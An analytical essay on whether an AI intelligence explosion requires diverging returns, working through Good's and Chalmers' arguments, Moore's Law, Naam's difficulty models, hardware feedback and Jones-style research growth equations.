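# Does an intelligence explosion need diverging returns? Software self-improvement, chip design and Moore's Law

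## The self-improvement loop and Moore's Law

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes mainly from AI doing the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. Whether such an explosion could happen depends largely on whether AIs become better researchers fast enough to make up for the fact that further improvements probably get harder to find. Computer chips complicate this comparison because better chips also make AI more capable, and chips have improved at a fairly steady pace for decades.

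### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

He left the repetition implicit, but the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is then better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, its successor can be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to that successor and to each one after it.

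Chalmers also identified the step most open to challenge, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could be false because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems need not be better designers, or because returns diminish, so that the same increase in intelligence adds less design ability with each generation. Even if the thesis is true, a disaster could interrupt the sequence, or people could decide to prevent it.

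Good had described the loop more concretely in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). People would educate a machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. The date was badly wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably didn't.

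Parts of the loop now exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists cases in which researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, speed up matrix multiplication and help write the code of new AI systems. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's software (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by about as much as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty".

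This evidence deserves some caution. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Salvaggio adds that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He points to a test in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers. The agents managed the engineering but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed, so a company that automates most of its coding can still depend on people to decide what is worth coding.

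### Software, better chips and more chips

An AI working on its successor could improve several things, including its software, to get more capability out of the same chips. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, is a recent training method that does not need a new kind of chip. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce text like its correct answers. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the improvement in coding and mathematics that users noticed in early 2025.

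Better chips do more computation per chip, per dollar or per watt. For example, the first integrated circuits, in 1961, had lines about 25 micrometres wide. By 1975, according to Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), manufacturers could print lines of 5 micrometres, so they could fit many more components into the same area of silicon.

Making more chips is different from making better ones. A manufacturer that opens a second factory for an existing design adds to the world's computing power without improving the design. The two are easy to confuse because an AI company that doubles its computing power may have bought better chips or just more of the old ones.

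In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. They expect AI to take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because each round only requires training a new model, while chip production has the longest because each round requires building new factories.

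These delays differ greatly in length, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives rough orders of magnitude. A system can redesign its scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades. Software might therefore go through many rounds of improvement before chip-making technology has gone through one, so it makes sense to model software improvement on fixed hardware first and then let the hardware improve.

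### What Moore's Law measures

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name for steady exponential improvement in computing generally, and this looser use causes confusion in arguments about AI.

Gordon Moore's original claim was narrower than either. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one circuit to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain point more of the circuits are defective and the cost per component rises. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year,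 and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much over the next ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He based this projection on just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later, Moore broke the trend down into its causes. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 makes sixteen doublings, or growth of about 65,000 times. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed the rest to clever design, which used less of the chip's surface for insulation and wiring and more for working components. He thought design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. That forecast is the familiar version of Moore's Law.

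Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, called Moore's Law a law. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject describes it as an observation that became a target for Intel and its competitors, not a law of nature. The doubling has continued fairly steadily over the long run. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. That is an increase of about 33 million times, or almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years. These two endpoints don't show whether the pace slowed in between.

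Moore's Law is also used more loosely to describe trends in speed and price. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which AI designs faster processors and then runs on them. His argument assumes that processing speed doubles at regular intervals. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise treats the exponential rise in computing speed as "a version of Moore's Law". Other writers mean computation per dollar. Speed, computation per dollar and transistor count are different quantities, and they need not grow at the same rate. In 1965, for example, Moore forecast that over five years the most economical circuit size would grow from 50 components to about 1,000, a factor of 20, while the cost of each component would fall by a factor of 10.

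The speed and price of computation matter more for an intelligence explosion than the number of transistors on a chip. An AI researcher works faster if its chip does more computation per second, and a company can run more such researchers if computation gets cheaper. Transistor counts could keep doubling with little benefit to the feedback loop if speed and price barely improved. The loop could also continue after growth in transistor counts slowed, if designers found other ways to make computation cheaper.

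### Growth that levels off and growth that does not

Suppose a capability score starts at 1, the first round of improvement adds a half, and each later round adds half as much as the one before (1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875). The score converges, meaning that it gets closer and closer to 2 but never passes it. If each round instead doubles the score (1, 2, 4, 8), it diverges, meaning that it eventually passes any finite number. This growth is also exponential, because every round multiplies the score by the same factor.

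Divergence requires neither exponential growth nor steady gains. If the score starts at 1 again and gains a half, then a third, then a quarter, it goes 1, 1.5, 1.83, 2.08. Each gain is smaller than the last, but the total still grows without limit, because there is always another group of gains that adds up to more than a half: a third plus a quarter, then the next four gains, then the next eight, and so on. The growth is very slow, with the score passing 5 at the 83rd number in the series and 10 only at the 12,367th.

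Returns diminish when each further improvement takes more effort than the last, or equivalently when the same effort yields a smaller improvement. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and a 2.5% gain in the one after. If the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began, so there is no explosion. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with each round's gain equal to 10% divided by the round number, intelligence never levels off, although it takes about 620 rounds to double. Returns diminish in both sequences, and the first two gains are identical, so an observer could not tell from those two rounds alone which sequence was under way.

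Each improvement can also take more work than the last without slowing progress. Suppose every round of research doubles an AI's capability, an AI with twice the capability does research twice as fast, and the first round takes a year. If each round requires three times as much work as the one before, the second takes a year and a half and the third two and a quarter years, so progress slows. If each requires only one and a half times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third under seven, so progress speeds up. Progress speeds up when the AI's research speed grows by a larger factor each round than the work required. Growth models express this comparison in a single number, the returns parameter *r*.

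Self-improvement can also continue forever without speeding up much. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Each doubling of intelligence then adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress. Over a time *T*, intelligence grows roughly like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. This growth diverges, meaning it has no ceiling, but few people would call it an explosion. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines, like chess, has diminishing returns of this kind, but acknowledges that nobody knows for sure. If it does, Good was too confident in writing that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

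Some evidence from hardware points the same way. The Global Priorities Institute's summary cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But how much this shows depends on the scale. Researchers usually score chess programs in Elo points, and Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, a program that gains Elo points at a constant rate is also improving exponentially, measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Switching to a logarithmic scale can therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot make unlimited growth level off, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

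It is an open question whether an intelligence explosion needs divergence. In a note to his 1962 essay, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. This definition is about speed and allows for a limit. A rise that levels off might still be enormous if the limit is far above human ability and AI approaches it quickly.

The other open question is how better hardware affects the answer. The number series above describe a loop that must produce all its own gains. In some models of AI research, including a simple one by the writer Ramez Naam, progress under that condition levels off because the difficulty of building a more intelligent mind grows faster than the AI's ability to build one. But chips may keep improving whatever AI does, or AI may speed up their improvement, and progress that would level off on fixed hardware might then continue.

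## Difficulty models, without and with steady hardware progress

A difficulty model starts from an assumption about how hard it is to build a mind of a given intelligence, then works out whether each AI in a series can build a better one. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), took his assumption from chemistry. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times over since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. An exact answer requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need computation proportional to N², where N is the size of the system, so doubling the size quadruples the computation.

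Naam suspected that designing minds is similar, and that a mind twice as intelligent is much more than twice as hard to build. In a second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, he suggested that difficulty might rise with the square or cube of intelligence, or even exponentially. This is an analogy, and minds have no agreed equivalent of N, which is well defined in chemistry.

### Baumbart's spreadsheet

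Paul Baumbart, a reader of the posts, put several of these assumptions into a spreadsheet and charted the results. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a critical essay by Gwern, reproduces his chart. The chart's caption defines intelligence as the "ability to do A.I. R&D" and assumes that an AI of level 1 can create an AI of level 2. If difficulty grows with the square of the level, level 2 is four times as hard to develop as level 1. Naam reported that linear difficulty led to a runaway, while every other curve levelled off.

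The following rule is a reconstruction from the caption, not Baumbart's own formula. Let the difficulty of building a mind of level *y* be *y* to the power *p*. An AI of level 1 can build level 2, so in one round it can do a job of difficulty 2^*p*. An AI of level *x* is *x* times as good at research, so in the same time it can do a job *x* times as hard. Setting that equal to the difficulty of the next level gives:

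next level = 2 × (current level)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the level doubles every round. With *p* = 2, the levels run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approach 4. With *p* = 3, they approach 2.83. If the difficulty of level *y* is instead *e* to the power *y*, the same reasoning makes each level 2 plus the natural logarithm of the previous one, and the levels approach a limit of about 3.15.

Naam's figures support the reconstruction for *p* = 2. He considered an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. That AI could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the successor could design one 19% more intelligent still, and the total gain would level off at a doubling. The reconstructed series goes from 2 to 2.83 (up 41%), then to 3.36 (up 19%), and approaches 4, double its starting value.

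The fit is less certain for the steeper curves. Naam described the exponential curve as the lowest on the chart, but in the reconstruction it ends slightly above the cubic one. Either the chart had no cubic curve or Baumbart's formula differed in some detail from the reconstructed one.

In the original version of Naam's first post, an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself". Naam's example starts from a team and an AI that already surpasses it, while Baumbart's series starts from an AI of level 1, but that difference cannot explain a decline. Naam probably divided by the square root of 2, which gives about 70%, when he should have multiplied by it, which gives the increase of about 40% in the updated post.

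Under the reconstructed rule, an AI that starts above the limit can still build a weaker one. With *p* = 2, an AI of level 16 would build one of level 8. But it could copy itself instead, as Gwern objected to the 70% example, so the rule makes sense only for an AI that starts below the limit.

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. How close matters a great deal, because for any *p* above 1 the series levels off at 2 to the power *p*/(*p* − 1), which is 8 for *p* = 1.5 and 2,048 for *p* = 1.1. With *p* = 1.1, the series passes 1,000 in the 25th round. Both series converge, but an AI a thousand times better at research than the one that started the series is very different from one eight times better.

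### Where the ceiling comes from

The levelling-off depends on two features of the rule. Each AI gets one round to design its successor, however hard the job is. It also has to do all the work for the next level, without building on what earlier AIs worked out.

Under the square law, the AI stuck at level 4 spends a full round designing another AI of level 4. It could design one of level 5.66 in two rounds, or one of level 8 in four. If each AI instead keeps working until it has designed a successor twice as good as itself, the doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds. The series reaches level 2 after 1 round, level 4 after 3, level 8 after 7 and level 16 after 15, so growth is linear and has no ceiling. Under the cube law, the doublings take 1, 4, 16 and 64 rounds, so the series reaches level 16 only after 85 rounds, but it still has no ceiling.

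Giving each AI credit for earlier work also removes the ceiling. Let *x*^*p* now be the total research needed to get from nothing to level *x*. The next small step up costs an amount proportional to *x*^(*p* − 1), and an AI of level *x* supplies research at a rate proportional to *x*. Dividing one by the other gives the speed of progress:

speed of progress ∝ *x*^(2 − *p*)

With *p* = 1, speed is proportional to the level, so growth is exponential. With *p* = 1.5, speed is proportional to the square root of the level, and the level grows with the square of time. With *p* = 2, speed is constant and growth is linear. With *p* = 3, speed falls as the level rises, and the level grows with the square root of time. The level has no ceiling in any of these four cases. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists these standard solutions among many others.

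The same model is often written with intelligence as a function of accumulated research. Under the square law, intelligence equals the square root of the research done so far. In the most pessimistic common version, which corresponds to exponential difficulty, intelligence is only the logarithm of accumulated research. Suppose an AI in this version starts at level 1 and adds research each unit of time in proportion to its level. It reaches only about level 16.6 after a million units, and getting to level 30 takes about 370 billion. Its intelligence still diverges, since it grows without limit, but far too slowly to count as an explosion.

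So the convergence in Baumbart's chart comes from the fixed rounds and the fresh starts as much as from the difficulty of the problem. There is still no explosion, at least under the steeper laws, because linear growth is not a runaway and the percentage growth rate keeps falling for every *p* above 1. Naam's conclusion about speed therefore holds on fixed hardware, although growth has no ceiling.

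An explosion is still possible if research has diminishing returns. When *p* = 1, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much research as the one before, even though returns look constant because twice the research brings twice the intelligence. Growth is exponential only because the AI doing the research has also doubled its output. Many improvements, such as a trick that makes training 10% more efficient, multiply what the AI can already do instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If such tricks were always equally hard to find, every doubling would take the same amount of research, and a self-improving AI would accelerate.

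Improvements probably get harder to find. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay sceptical of rapid self-improvement, describes each improvement by two numbers: the factor by which it multiplies performance and the intellectual labour it requires. The essay predicts that an AI will make the easiest and most fruitful improvements first. Progress can still speed up as improvements get harder, so the dispute is about how quickly the difficulty rises. In the model with accumulated research, the returns parameter *r* is 1/*p*, so a square law (*p* = 2) gives *r* = 1/2.

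### Hardware that improves from outside

Naam was explicit about one omission. The curves "do not include the benefit of getting new hardware over time", he wrote, or the general speed-up from Moore's Law for as long as it lasts. Adding that benefit to the reconstruction takes one change. Suppose hardware becomes *g* times faster between one round and the next, whatever the AI does. After *n* such improvements an AI does *g*^*n* times as much research in a round as it would have done on the original hardware, so:

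next level = 2 × (*g*^*n* × current level)^(1/*p*)

For *p* = 2 and hardware that doubles between rounds, the levels are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On fixed hardware, the same difficulty law gave 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67. Each successor is still harder to build than the last, but the AI building it has more computation to work with.

For any *p* above 1, the logarithm of the level eventually rises by (log *g*)/(*p* − 1) each round. To see why, suppose the level eventually grows by a constant factor *f* per round. Research per round then grows by a factor of *f* × *g*, because the AI is *f* times better and its hardware *g* times faster. The difficulty of the next level grows by a factor of *f*^*p*. These factors are equal only if *f*^*p* = *f* × *g*, so *f* = *g*^(1/(*p* − 1)). Every series in the table starts at level 1, and hardware speed doubles between rounds.

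| Difficulty of level *x* | Limit on fixed hardware | Level after ten rounds with doubling hardware | Long-run growth with doubling hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (*p* = 1) | none | 36 quadrillion | growth factor itself doubles every round |
| *x*^1.5 | 8 | about 136,000 | fourfold per round |
| *x*² | 4 | 1,024 | twofold per round |
| *x*³ | 2.83 | about 54 | 1.41-fold per round |
| *e*^*x* | 3.15 | about 10.5 | about 0.7 added per round |

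Outside hardware progress thus turns every power-law curve that levelled off into an exponential one. Their growth rate settles at a level that depends on how quickly the hardware improves, rather than continuing to rise. Only linear difficulty, which already gave exponential growth on fixed hardware, now gives super-exponential growth.

When hardware grows exponentially and *p* is above 1, the long-run growth rate is the hardware's growth rate divided by *p* − 1, whether each AI starts from scratch or gets credit for earlier research. The length of a round doesn't affect this rate either, because shorter rounds each bring less hardware progress but there are more of them in a year. On fixed hardware, however, whether an AI gets credit for earlier research determines whether there is a ceiling.

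Measured in doublings, AI self-improvement supplies half of this growth under the square law and only a third under the cube law. Under the square law, if researchers of fixed ability ran on the improving hardware, the level they could design would rise by a factor of 1.41 for every doubling of hardware speed. With self-improvement, it rises by a factor of 2. An intelligence explosion has to come mainly from AI doing the research, so exponential growth of this kind might not count as one even if it were fast.

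The answer changes when difficulty is nearly linear. With *p* = 1.1, the loop supplies about nine tenths of the growth, and each doubling of hardware speed eventually multiplies the level by 1,024. If hardware speed doubled every two years, research ability would eventually improve about a thousandfold every two years. That pace takes some dozens of rounds to build up, so it would matter in practice only if rounds were short. Most people would still call this steady growth an explosion, even though progress under the same difficulty law levels off on fixed hardware.

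The exponential growth lasts only as long as the hardware gains do. Under the square law, if hardware stops improving after ten doublings, when the AI has reached level 1,024, the next levels are 2,048, 2,896 and 3,444, and the series levels off at 4,096. This ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one without hardware progress. If research accumulates, there is no ceiling, but growth slows from exponential to linear. A slowdown in chip progress would therefore slow AI progress even if AI still did all of its own research.

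Naam's chemistry example shows how much outside hardware gains can achieve even when difficulty rises steeply. He estimated that computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. With a trillion times more computation per dollar, a method whose work grows as N², the rate Naam took from the fastest methods, can handle a system a million times larger for the same money. Chemistry remains hard because chemists want to simulate large systems accurately, and the more accurate methods scale much worse than N².

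Transistors per chip have risen 33-million-fold since 1972. The Global Priorities Institute's summary argues that computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent, so intelligence must grow more slowly than hardware. That is probably right, but intelligence could still have grown a lot. If it had grown with the square root of the transistor count, it would have risen about 5,700-fold.

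### When difficulty is exponential

Exponential difficulty is the one case in the table where steady hardware gains do not produce exponential growth. Each doubling of hardware speed adds roughly the same amount to the level of intelligence, so exponential hardware progress produces linear progress in intelligence. Naam described this pattern in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (2014), a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky about whether AI could improve very rapidly. His example was NP-hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of these problems exactly, and Naam argued that exponentially more computing power yields "something like linear progress" on them.

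Naam was talking about exact solutions. Delivery companies plan good routes without finding the shortest one. Similarly, an AI designing its successor would only need a design better than its own, not the best possible one, so the difficulty of exact solutions may be a poor guide to the difficulty of AI research.

Computer chess seems to offer more direct evidence. The post on the Princeton CITP blog charts the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards and finds a nearly straight line over more than 30 years. A lead of 100 Elo points means the stronger player can expect to score 64%, whatever the two ratings are. Computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially over the same period. This combination of exponential inputs and linear output matches the prediction in the last row of the table.

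But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and which row chess belongs in depends on the scale. If we measure a program's odds of winning instead, the same record fits one of the power laws. Baumbart's definition determines the scale in principle, because an AI of level 2 must do AI research twice as well as one of level 1, but chess ratings don't measure research ability. The chess record shows that steady hardware gains can accompany steady gains in rating points, but not whether research ability would rise linearly or exponentially.

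### Hertling's reply

The novelist William Hertling answered Naam's posts in 2014. He agreed that there would be no hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it within minutes, days or weeks. His own reason was that AIs would have to test their improvements. Suppose the first AI comparable to a human needs 10,000 computers and tries 1,000 ideas for a better version. Each idea takes 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checking that nothing else has got worse. One round therefore takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, because each idea needs all the computers and the AI cannot try them in parallel.

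Hertling disagreed with Naam about what happens next. He took Moore's Law to mean that computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, an AI that initially needs 10,000 computers would need about 100 after ten years and only one after twenty. Alternatively, it could keep all 10,000 and run up to 10,000 times faster. Hertling called this a soft takeoff. It starts with one AI and leads, twenty years later, to a civilisation of AIs that all think faster than people, though none has to be more intelligent than the first.

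This also answers another of Naam's arguments, that the first AI more intelligent than a person would still be far less capable than the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it. Hertling accepted that but expected copies of the AI to make up the difference. He compared it to chess, guessing that the world has hundreds or a few thousand very strong human players but millions of computers that can run the best program.

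Running more copies of an AI is not quite the same as increasing its intelligence in Baumbart's sense. Ten thousand copies are 10,000 times as good at research as one only if they can divide the work without waiting for each other or duplicating results. Running one AI 10,000 times faster avoids that problem, but it does not speed up experiments in the physical world.

Hertling's hardware argument also weakens his testing argument, though he did not point this out. After ten years of the progress he assumed, the original AI would need only 100 of its 10,000 computers. It could then run 100 tests at once and finish a round in 5 days instead of 500. Rounds would stay long only if newer AIs grew large enough to use up the extra computing power. That could well happen, but the delay would then be a choice, since the AI could use the better hardware to run smaller models in faster rounds instead.

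### Hardware that the AI designs for itself

Naam left out Moore's Law, but he claimed that the curves do include "the benefit of designing new hardware for itself" and any speed-up the AI causes to Moore's Law. If so, letting AI improve chips would not change the curves. The reconstructed rule has no separate term for hardware, so the claim can be true only by the definition of intelligence, which is the ability to do AI research. An AI with faster chips does more research, so a level in Baumbart's chart could cover both software and self-designed hardware.

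On that reading, *p* must measure the difficulty of improving software and chips together, but Naam's reasons for expecting a high *p* concern only the design of minds. The combined *p* can be much lower than the *p* for either part. Suppose software and chips each follow a square law, and research ability is software quality multiplied by chip speed. An AI with 4 times the research ability can then build software twice as good and chips twice as fast, which gives its successor 4 times the research ability too. Difficulty is therefore linear for the combination, although progress in software or chips alone would level off. Setting *p* = 2 in the spreadsheet because software is hard to improve leaves out the benefit of better chips.

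Including a speed-up to Moore's Law while excluding Moore's Law itself creates a further problem. If chips would double in speed every two years without AI and every year with it, AI causes five of the ten doublings over ten years. Curves that followed Naam's description would have to count those five and omit the other five, but the reconstructed rule does not separate them.

Naam's best evidence about hardware loops is Intel. The company uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop has helped to sustain Moore's Law, but the doubling time has stayed roughly constant, so using computers to design computers need not cause a runaway. However, faster chips speed up the engineers' software but not their thinking. If AIs did the engineers' work, better chips would speed up that thinking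 too, so Intel's record is weak evidence about that case.

The curves also hold the number of machines fixed. Suppose AIs can build more machines as well as do research, and the output of both activities is proportional to the number of machines multiplied by the intelligence of each. The number of machines would grow exponentially if intelligence stayed constant, and the growth rate itself would rise if intelligence increased with accumulated research. With any power law, however steep, growth then becomes faster than exponential, and in the idealised equations it reaches infinity at a finite date. Steeply diminishing returns to research cannot prevent this as long as raw materials and energy last, but each round now includes building factories, so the process would take years, whereas an explosion in software alone might take weeks.

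## The returns threshold in growth models

The difficulty model with accumulated research is a special case of an equation that economists use for research in general. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, in a theory of growth where new ideas become harder to find:

speed of progress in *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

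The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's results, so Jones took λ to be at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed. If β is 0, *A* grows by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, *A* grows by the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth halves each time *A* doubles. If β is 2, the absolute amount also halves each time *A* doubles.

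For any β above 0, a fixed workforce cannot keep technology growing exponentially. In Jones's theory, exponential growth continues because the population grows and supplies more researchers. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research labour. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, technology grows by 8% a year when the research workforce grows by 4% a year. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter *r*. When research labour grows at a steady rate, *r* is also the number of times *A* doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

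### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI does all the research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when *A* doubles, and let *C* be the computing power available to run them. Research labour is then *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes:

speed of progress in *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so that *r* exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ and the work needed for the next doubling by 2^β, so growth speeds up only if the first factor is larger.

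With *C* fixed, the amount of computing power affects the speed of the loop but not the threshold. More chips shorten every doubling by the same proportion. This holds only because the equation includes the chips that run the researchers but not the chips they need for experiments.

The table shows four doublings of *A* with λ = 1, assuming the first takes a month. It lists the research needed for each doubling as a multiple of the research needed for the first.

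| Doubling of *A* | Research needed, *r* = 0.7 | Time, *r* = 0.7 | Research needed, *r* = 1.4 | Time, *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1 to 2) | 1 | 30 days | 1 | 30 days |
| Second (2 to 4) | 2.7 | 41 days | 1.6 | 25 days |
| Third (4 to 8) | 7.2 | 55 days | 2.7 | 20 days |
| Fourth (8 to 16) | 19.5 | 74 days | 4.4 | 17 days |

The four doublings take about 200 days when *r* is 0.7 and 93 days when it is 1.4. The slower case comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which gives 100 days for a fifth doubling. Software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year, even though each doubling would take 35% longer than the last. When *r* is 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, and the total time never exceeds about 169 days, however many doublings there are.

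The research needed for each new idea rises in both cases, but only the loop with *r* = 0.7 slows down. Suppose each idea makes the software 10% more efficient, so the same chips can run 10% more AI researchers. With *r* = 1.4, each idea takes about 7% more research than the last, so the larger workforce finds it sooner. With *r* = 0.7, each idea takes about 15% more research, so it takes longer to find even with the extra researchers.

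### The difficulty exponent again

When λ is 1, β equals the difficulty exponent *p* in the model with accumulated research. Returns are therefore well below the threshold under the square and cube laws, and exactly at it under linear difficulty. A runaway on fixed hardware needs *p* below 1, meaning that reaching twice the level takes less than twice the total research.

Naam expected the opposite for intelligence. But *A* can also double because someone finds a way to run the same mind on half the chips, which may be much easier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion", since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. The paper treats it as a rough lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

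Duplicated effort makes the threshold harder to reach. In general, *r* is λ/*p*, so with *p* = 0.8 the loop speeds up if nobody duplicates work (λ = 1, *r* = 1.25) but slows down if λ is 0.75 (*r* = 0.94). This could matter a lot for AI, because the extra labour may come from thousands of copies of one system that tend to produce the same ideas.

An *r* of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence. But Forethought suggests people could keep growth near that point by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

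Some papers define *r* differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent on *A*, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the ratio is 0.5 and the exponent is 0. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. The two are nearly equal when β is close to 1, so a reader can easily miss the difference.

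### Research that AI does not do

The derivation assumes that AI does every part of the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain why that assumption matters. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth expand. Overall growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

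In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost all tasks, yet the economy grows at a steady exponential rate and workers still receive about two thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them are essential. Aghion and colleagues argue that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

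Suppose people must do a tenth of the work in every research project, at a fixed speed and after AI has done the rest. Even if AI does its part instantly, projects finish at most ten times faster. This caps research labour, so a loop with λ = 1 and *r* = 1.4 no longer speeds up. *A* eventually grows in proportion to time to the power 1.4, which is slower than any exponential. If AI later learns to do the remaining tenth, the original feedback returns.

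People could also divert some of the AI labour to other work, such as safety research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, using illustrative values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. If a constant half of the labour were diverted, *A* would still become infinite, but it would take about 2.6 times as long. Growth would slow to exponential if the diverted share rose with capability, reaching 47% when *A* had grown tenfold and 85% when it had grown a thousandfold.

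Those values give *r* = 1.39, but this result depends on λ being above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Jones assumed the opposite. With the same β and λ = 1, *r* would be 0.99, just below the threshold.

### Infinite growth at a finite date

If *r* is above 1, *A* in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date, so growth is singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this result depends on the equation's form, because growth can keep accelerating in rate without becoming singular.

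To see why, let the speed of progress be any positive function of the current level, *f*(*A*). A small gain *dA* takes a time of *dA*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is:

∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

Growth is singular exactly when this integral converges, so that the total time is finite. If *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so all the doublings together take one unit. If *f*(*A*) is *A*, every doubling takes the same time, and *A* never becomes infinite.

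The case *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* lies in between. *A* squares itself at equal intervals of time, for example going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, but *A* is finite on every date.

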